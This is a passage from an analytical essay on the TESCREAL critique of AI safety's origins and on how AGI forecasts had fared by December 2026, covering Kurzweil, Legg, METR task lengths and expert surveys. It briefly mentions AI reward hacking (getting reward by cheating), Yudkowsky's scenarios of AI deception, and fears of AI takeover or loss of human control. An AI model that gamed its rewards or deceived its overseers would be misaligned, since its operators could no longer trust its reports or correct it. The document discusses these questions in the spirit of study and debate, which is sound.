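The best-known attack on this inheritance comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly worked on AI ethics at Google, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the website Truthdig, according to the site's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. "Rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the evidence available, and longtermists think effects on the far future matter enormously.

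Gebru and Torres set out the argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, whose reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other six ideologies grew out of it or are closely connected with it, and many people belong to several of them.
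3. Their adherents expect either utopia or apocalypse, and many keep the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes and preoccupation with IQ.
4. Billionaires who share these views have paid for much of the effort to build AGI.
5. So the race to build AGI grew largely out of the eugenic tradition, and it harms marginalised people now while its leaders talk about safety.

The history behind the first two steps is mostly sound. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropians' list. Max More goes further in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, saying that most of today's transhumanism grew from the Extropians. He also credits members of the community with developing "AI and neural nets", which is hard to accept, since both are decades older than the Extropy Institute. More is making claims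 for a movement he founded, but the list's archives support what he says about its membership.

There is also some evidence for the third step. In 1996 Bostrom wrote in an email to the Extropians' list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message. His 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he thought the danger small because IQ scores were rising and genetic engineering would probably come first. Quotations like these show that some influential people held such views or took them seriously, but not how common the views are among the thousands of people who now work on AI safety.

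Gebru and Torres allow for this to some extent. Globaia, which turned their paper into a diagram, repeats their caveat that many people who work on AI are unaware of these ideologies. They claim that the ideologies drive the race, not that every participant believes in them. But their argument then depends mostly on the fourth step, which is hard to test. DeepMind's founders went to a Singularity Summit to find Thiel, and he invested in the company. But companies also build general systems because they expect to sell them, and the founders of the field already hoped to simulate every aspect of intelligence when they met at Dartmouth in 1956.

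One of Gebru and Torres's conclusions doesn't depend on this history. They argue that nobody can properly test a system intended for every purpose, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. They want researchers to build systems with a defined use instead. Yudkowsky, for quite different reasons, also thought that testing a general AI would reveal little about whether it was safe.

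### How later critics have used it

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute that Gebru founded, extends the argument to "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. It quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have more or less the same vision of the future. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, makes a related but more cautious claim, treating transhumanism as one of several expressions of the belief that technology is the best way to solve any problem. It also recognises that longtermism can lead people either to criticise or to justify the pursuit of AGI.

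In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro draw on the work of Gebru and Torres to explain why AI safety papers rarely mention race. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety's share of the papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent, overtaking AI ethics, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro conclude that the neglect of racism is a feature of the safety community's intellectual roots.

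Part of that result follows from how they sorted the papers. They assigned each paper to only one field and included discrimination in their definition of ethics but not of safety, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. Another of their figures avoids this problem. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a matter of safety. This is good evidence that the fields are divided, but not of why. Safety researchers might leave race out because of eugenic roots, or because another field with its own conferences already studies it.

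Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the same division through co-authorship. They analysed 6,442 papers and found that about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. The division isn't complete, however, because about half of the researchers with at least two papers had work that matched the keywords for both fields.

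### Replies to Gebru and Torres

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares this to the way Republicans and Democrats both take liberal democracy for granted. An outsider would want to know about these shared assumptions before the disagreements.

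But people can take part in the same discussions without holding the same beliefs. Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Hughes's 2013 survey found that transhumanists were similarly divided over singularitarianism.

Torres argues that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions of imaginary ones. Brennan answers that the real disagreement is about facts, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone in 30 years, whatever their philosophy.

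Whether Brennan is right depends on how large the risk is. With eight billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act even for someone who gives future people no weight. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected deaths would number eight, and only the value of future people could justify a large effort. Brennan says that hardly anyone working on AI in these movements is motivated by odds that small. This seems true of the people who publish forecasts, so the dispute about philosophy is partly about dates and probabilities.

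Transhumanism's eugenic ancestry is also limited evidence against the movement today. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced regression, and his follower Karl Pearson developed much of the mathematics of correlation. Every machine learning researcher uses their methods, including those who study discrimination. Gebru and Torres would answer that discriminatory attitudes have survived among transhumanists, whereas a statistical method cannot hold attitudes. That distinction is fair, but it makes their case depend on evidence about transhumanists' current attitudes rather than on the movement's origins.

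### Sources outside transhumanism

The central worry about machines with the wrong goals is older than the organised movement. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have put into it. But Wiener was warning about a machine that does exactly what people put into it, which is also the danger in Yudkowsky's example of a galaxy of tiny smiling faces.

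Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, more than twenty years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Yudkowsky credited him with the idea at the 2007 Summit. Someone could construct most of the argument of *Superintelligence* from Wiener's warning and Good's idea without reading any transhumanist writing.

The problems that most safety researchers work on also have roots in ordinary machine learning. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and say that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, turned their concerns into a technical programme. The paper deals with five problems:

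- avoiding harmful side effects;
- stopping a system from getting its reward by cheating;
- supervising work that is expensive to check;
- letting a system explore without causing accidents;
- coping with conditions that differ from those in training.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," Amodei and his colleagues wrote about accidents with systems such as cleaning robots, and said that discussing them doesn't require extreme scenarios. Roytburg and Miller connect the paper's discussion of side effects with Bostrom's paperclip factory, and its discussion of reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deception. The ideas are similar, but statisticians had long studied how models perform when conditions change, and anyone who trains a machine with rewards soon sees it earn them without doing the intended task.

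They did have some contact with the older circle. Amodei had been on the phone call about the Singularity Institute in 2011, and Olah had appeared at the 2012 Summit with other recipients of a fellowship that Thiel funded. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, had argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff for years. These contacts make it likely that they knew something of Yudkowsky's arguments when they came to the subject, but don't show that they took the five problems from him.

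Some of the best-known recent warnings came from people outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton spent his career on neural networks, and Silva and Oduro quote him as saying that digital intelligence might replace humans as "the apex intelligence", which he considers a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Bengio, who had doubted Bostrom's argument in 2015, began warning in 2023 about the loss of human control. Both changed their minds after seeing what their own methods could do.

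Wiener and Good had stated the main worries by 1965, but hardly anyone worked on them full-time for the next thirty-five years. The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute paid people to do so when few university departments would have hired them, and Thiel and Tallinn covered some of the cost. Without them, machine learning researchers might well have taken up the subject once their systems became powerful, as Hinton and Bengio did, but they would probably have started later and with fewer people who had already thought about it.

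## How the forecasts have held up, to December 2026

All the forecasts that put superhuman AI before 2022 have failed. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI and Legg's date of 2028 are still open, and some leaders of AI companies now give similar dates. Critics tried to judge such forecasts long before their dates arrived, by looking for signs of bias in how people chose the dates.

### Do people predict AI for the end of their own lives?

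In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of mind uploading and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Kevin Kelly took up her idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named after her and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies.

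Kelly's Maes–Garreau law is that most favourable predictions about future technology give a date within the predictor's own lifetime. He and a researcher gathered all the predictions of the Singularity they could find. Half gave a date the predictor would live to see if they reached 100. This is weak support for the law, because half isn't most, and any date up to sixty years away would count for a forty-year-old. Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place the future they can imagine before then, which would explain the pattern even if they had no wish to live forever.

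In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on a much larger collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. He and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. If people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their lives, the predicted date should usually be close to their expected date of death, but the two were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22 per cent).

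Armstrong and Sotala tested a narrower law than Kelly's. Someone who expects AI thirty years before their own death fits Kelly's wording but counts against the law in their test. If people choose dates to suit their lifespans, older people should predict shorter waits, but in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. Some people may still have picked dates that suited them, but this doesn't seem to be a general habit.

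### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had given similar timescales. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no category of predictor stood out.

They had expected experts to do badly. People's judgment improves when they do similar tasks many times and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI is predicting a single event and may wait decades for the result.

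Still, a prediction isn't wrong just because it resembles earlier ones that failed. Someone who says every year that AI is twenty years away will be wrong every time until twenty years before AI arrives, when they will be right without having reasoned any better.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind", which is steady work, and insight. Managers can usually estimate how long a large project will take, at least if they aren't working on it themselves, and Moore's law is predictable because it averages the efforts of many engineers. Nobody can estimate the timing of an insight this way. Forecasters such as Bostrom and Moravec, who expected AI to arrive when computers match the brain, treated it as grind. Armstrong and Sotala argued that forecasters must first show that AI needs no new insights, and that many had not done so. They thought the case for whole brain emulation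 was one of the few that did.

Their example of unpredictable insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They took its age as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent checks by 27 November.

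The proof supports Armstrong and Sotala's point, since nobody in 2012 had good grounds to predict it for 2026. It also blurs their distinction between steady work and insight. Companies improved AI models partly through steady work on chips, data and training, and one of those models then helped supply an insight that mathematicians had lacked for 167 years.

### Did any group stand out?

AI Impacts revised the collection of predictions, removing survey results, duplicates and repeated forecasts by the same person, among other entries, and adding a few that were missing. This reduced the 95 predictions to 65. It then sorted the predictors into smaller groups and recorded the year by which each person implied that human-level AI would be more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians:

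| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

These figures undercut the claim that everyone predicts alike. Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts, but their experts included both AGI researchers, who expected AI early, and other AI researchers, who expected it later. Their non-experts probably included a similar mixture of futurists and more sceptical people. Two mixed groups like these can give similar forecasts overall even when the subgroups within them disagree by decades.

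The figures do not show that any group predicts well. The eighteen-year gap between AGI researchers and the rest of the field could come from the AGI researchers' better knowledge, from self-selection, or from overconfidence about their own projects. Only better knowledge would be a reason to trust their dates. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) compared the predictions with the pattern each explanation would produce and found that all three fitted roughly.

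If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the futurists and AGI researchers will have been closest. That would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the samples are tiny and a group selected for optimism would also look accurate if progress happened to be fast. The samples also include only people who chose to make a public prediction, and AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people tend to give dates about a decade later.

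### The dated forecasts against events

The table below lists the main forecasts with a date or date range. Some could count as either right or wrong today, depending on how one interprets the forecaster's words.

| Forecast | Date given | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of the century | Failed |
| Good, 1970: the same | 1983 to 2003 | Failed |
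| Moravec, 1978: machines that think as well as people, if software keeps pace | From about 1988 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: the Singularity | 2021 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000: advanced nanotechnology | By 2010 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: the Singularity Institute's AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020 | Failed |
| Voss, 2007: human-level AI | Before 2017 | Failed |
| Goertzel, 2007: a positive Singularity, "if we really, really try" | 2016 | Failed |
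| Moravec, 1988: human equivalence | 2028 | Open |
| Eder, 1993: the Singularity | 2035 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998: a case for superhuman AI | By 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: a Singularity or extinction | 2025, or 2040 at the latest | Open, but the central date has passed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Hanson, 2008: whole brain emulation | 2028 to 2068 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010: human-level AI would be a surprise within thirty years | Not before 2040 | Open |
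| Allen and Greaves, 2011: no singularity by Kurzweil's date | Not before 2045 | Open |
| Solomonoff, 1985: nearly human problem-solving in some technical professions | 1996 to 2050 | Depends on what counts as "nearly human" |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Depends on whether people working with AI count |
| Kurzweil, 2002: a machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Depends on the test |
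| Legg, 2009: human-level AI | 2028 on average | Depends on what counts as human-level |

Good's 1965 forecast is a mild failure. He said only that the event was more probable than not, and about four in ten events given a 60 per cent chance should fail to happen. Yudkowsky's failed forecasts from 2000 and 2001 are more serious because he based a plan of action on the dates.

Most of the failed forecasts gave a date within 25 years, while most of the open ones looked at least thirty years ahead. A prediction made in 2005 about 2045 can't have failed yet, however poor its reasoning, so this difference doesn't show that people who forecast distant dates are better forecasters. But Yudkowsky, Voss and Goertzel were all forecasting the results of work they wanted to do themselves, which fits Grace's suggestion that AGI researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take.

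### The hardware forecast

Bostrom's predictions about hardware came true. Supercomputers had passed his lower estimate of the brain's computing power by 2005, and he expected them to reach the higher one, 10¹⁷ ops, between 2015 and 2024. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ in June 2018. Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ two years later, exceeding even Bostrom's unrounded estimate of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. In March 2026, the Russian news agency РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* described modern systems as running at the scale of 10¹⁸.

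From the end of 1997 to Summit, the supercomputer speed record doubled about every fifteen months, halfway between the twelve and eighteen months that Bostrom had assumed. He had doubted that anyone could rely on Moore's law after 2012, but the trend continued past that year.

None of these machines became intelligent when it passed the brain's estimated computing power. The figures were estimates of only one thing AI might need. Bostrom's forecast for superintelligence itself is harder to score, because by 2008 he put the chance of it arriving by 2033 at less than 50%. Neither an arrival by then nor a longer wait would clearly prove him wrong.

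### Kurzweil, Kapor and the Turing test

In March 2026 Kurzweil was still predicting that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045, according to РИА Новости. He puts the accuracy of his forecasts at 86 per cent. He recalled that the 2029 date alarmed people when he first gave it in 1999, and that Stanford organised a conference where participants thought AI would take a hundred years. In 2024 he told Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change the date.

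He hadn't always been so consistent. *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* records that in 1990 he expected machines to pass the test in about 2020. In both 1990 and 1999, therefore, he expected a wait of about thirty years, as Platt's law predicts. He hasn't changed the date since 1999, and it is now three years away.

In May 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego published a study that they described as the first empirical evidence of a modern AI system passing the Turing test (quoted in CounterPunch, *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism*, 2026). *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two language models convinced people they were human. This counts against Mitchell Kapor's argument that a machine can't learn enough from text to talk like a person, since language models learn mostly from text.

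This doesn't settle Kapor's bet with Kurzweil, which has stricter rules and ends only when the Long Now Foundation, its administrator, announces a winner. The Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only on that announcement, gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance in July 2025. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put his chance at 85 per cent in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

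Metaculus users were less confident about a similar question. Their median date for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, with a range that extended to October 2033. If the two tests are about equally hard, 85 per cent by the end of 2029 looks too high. Kurzweil is more likely to win than lose, but a strict judge or an unlucky ranking could still defeat him.

### Legg, Hassabis, Goertzel and Yudkowsky

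Shane Legg has also stuck to the date he forecast. According to Aigazine, in a chart he published in 2009 he put the most likely time for human-level AI in the mid-2020s and the average near 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November Inc. Russia reported that he had raised that estimate to 65 per cent.

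But Legg now applies the date to what he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" could do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He would accept that minimal AGI has arrived when a system passes tests of all the typical tasks and teams of people with full access to it have searched for months without finding a weak point. If "human-level" in 2009 meant something closer to full AGI, he now expects it several years later than he did then, even though the date he gives hasn't changed.

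Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has changed his forecast much faster. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which is a reason to be a little careful with his dates.

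Ben Goertzel, whose nine-year forecast ran out in 2016, now expects AGI by 2029, as he told Shapira in the 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He thinks superintelligence would follow within months, and he is still optimistic that it would be good for people.

Yudkowsky thinks naming particular years is harmful. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about what superhuman AI would do rather than when it will arrive. He has gone from giving the most specific dates in the movement to giving none, so people can't test his current view by waiting for a predicted year.

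### What AI can do now

By December 2026, AI could do much of the intellectual work that earlier forecasters had treated as a sign of human-level intelligence. It could converse well enough to pass for a person in some experiments, write software and contribute to major discoveries in mathematics. The physicist Nathaniel Craig used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a new way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice of points in space and time, something physicists had been trying to do for more than fifty years.

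METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long each would take a human professional. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) says the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. The length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every four months, and METR had run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models.

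Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, gives several reasons not to read this as the end of human work. METR's tasks are clearly specified, and programming is probably what AI does best, because results can be checked automatically and used for training. The people who set the human times were also new to the code they worked on, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. The models' failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. When models succeed half the time overall, they always complete about a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest, so a company can't replace its programmers with AI that never manages a third of their work.

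AI also does worse at messy real-world work. Researchers have put AI models in charge of simulated vending machines, a real café and a real shop, and Wiblin reports that the models still struggle to run a business. Hassabis says that models also lose track of information over long tasks, sometimes make basic errors in reasoning, and don't keep learning from new experiences as people do.

AI is already superhuman at some things, but it can't yet do the full range of human intellectual work. Legg said in September that it was premature to say AGI had arrived, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently said it had. Vinge's forecast is easier to defend because he counted people made smarter by computers as one route to superhuman intelligence. A mathematician who proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude looks like a good example.

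### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that improve machines, and this has begun in a limited way. Anthropic says Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code and contributes substantially to making new versions of Claude more capable. That figure would probably have astonished earlier forecasters, but it doesn't mean research is five times as fast.

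Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and AI takes over four fifths of that. They still have to do the other 60 per cent of their work and the remaining 8 per cent of coding:

1 ÷ (0.60 + 0.08) = 1.47

They would work about one and a half times as fast. As Wiblin points out, coding is only part of AI research and takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. Other parts of the job, such as choosing what to investigate over many months, may be much harder to automate. Hanson made a similar point in 1998, that better tools for chip designers had not sped up Moore's law.

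The record of overall progress is also ambiguous. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about forty tests of AI, has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did from 2022 to 2024. The speedup could look like the start of an intelligence explosion, but it began more than a year before AI agents became good enough to take over much of the programming. It coincided with the first "reasoning" models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. Since then, progress has continued at the faster pace, whereas an explosion would make it keep accelerating.

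### How soon superintelligence might follow

Forecasters still disagree about the speed of takeoff as much as about dates. Goertzel expects takeoff to last months, while Kurzweil expects sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity.

Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind has set out four routes from AGI to superintelligence, summarised in the Russian report *Что будет после AGI* (2026):

- Companies could keep increasing models' size, training data and computing power.
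- Researchers could find new methods that overcome the limits of current models.
- Very many AIs could work together, as people do in companies.
- AI could improve its own programs, training methods and chips.

Genewein thinks that simply running AI agents faster and in greater numbers might produce some forms of superintelligence. Allowing for physical and economic limits, he cautiously estimates that the number of AI agents of a given quality that people can run could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within a decade. Bostrom reasoned similarly in 1998, when he expected faster hardware and the copying of skills to take AI past the human level.

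But each route has obstacles. Good data is running short, and large groups of AIs lose time coordinating and can spread one another's mistakes. If a model can't do a task, a thousand copies of it may all fail in the same way. Human-level AI could therefore soon do much more human-level work, but be slow to reach work that no human organisation could do.

### The latest expert forecasts

The largest recent survey gives much later dates than Legg or Hassabis. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and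 a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees before 2100. Without that assumption, the median answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039.

The survey's definition was also much stricter than Legg's. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks that don't require physical work. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as a person. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what most people can do. It could arrive in 2028 and still be decades from meeting the panel's standard, for example because it remained worse than a lawyer at the 90th percentile. Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 also used an easier standard, a machine that could do most jobs as well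 as a typical person, and the median date across all its respondents was 2040. The later date in 2026 therefore doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic.

The same panel seems to have underestimated near-term progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was close to the December forecast, seven months early. One miss doesn't prove that 2050 is too late, but forecasters now get the kind of quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought they lacked.

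Some economists remain sceptical about superhuman AI. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares it to fusion power, which people have long said is twenty years away. He means that the predicted date keeps receding. That was true of many twentieth-century forecasts, but Kurzweil's date has not receded since 1999, nor Legg's since 2009. Quiggin also says that Kurzweil's book previewed nearly all the claims people were making in 2026, and that he had already sketched the relevant analysis of AI and economic growth when he reviewed it in 2005.

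### How a date can be right when the reasoning is weak

If human-level AI arrives in about 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the year three decades in advance. That would be impressive, but it would not show that he understood how it would happen, because with enough forecasters someone will be close by chance. If twenty people are assigned dates spaced five years apart over a century, one of them will be within two and a half years of any event in that century, even if the dates are assigned at random.

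A forecaster's errors can also cancel out. Genewein estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year over the past decade, or 58-fold. Kurzweil's curve implied about 1,700-fold between 2016 and 2026, so hardware became cheaper much more slowly than he expected. But the efficiency of training algorithms improved three- to sixfold a year, and even the lower rate comes to about 59,000-fold over ten years, far more than enough to make up for the shortfall in hardware. Companies also spent more on computers, and Genewein estimates that all three trends together increased the effective computing power for AI at least tenfold a year.

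Kurzweil had expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, and Bostrom had guessed that neuroscientists would know enough to do this by 2012. That year, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the modern boom in AI. But its makers trained it with backpropagation, which Bostrom had thought would scale badly, and they didn't need the brain's learning rules.

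Forecasts based on hardware were still better than random guesses, because faster computers mattered. They made it practical to train large networks on huge amounts of data, and the results attracted money for larger ones. Moravec was right that more computing power changes which methods work. He and Kurzweil identified one important cause of AI progress, which helped bring about others that they had left out or misunderstood.

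Armstrong and Sotala suggested finding such gaps by imagining that history had differed in some way a forecaster's model ignores, and asking whether the prediction would still hold. For example, if chips had improved just as they did but people had never put billions of pages of text online, Kurzweil's hardware curve would have given the same date, even though companies would have had far less text to train language models on.

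Legg's reasoning does better on this test. In an interview described in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023), he explained that he had expected data and computing power to grow, and had thought people would have a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use both. Data and computing power did grow, and people found such algorithms. He couldn't have derived the year 2028 from these developments with any precision, but he identified the main ingredients of modern AI before anyone had combined them.
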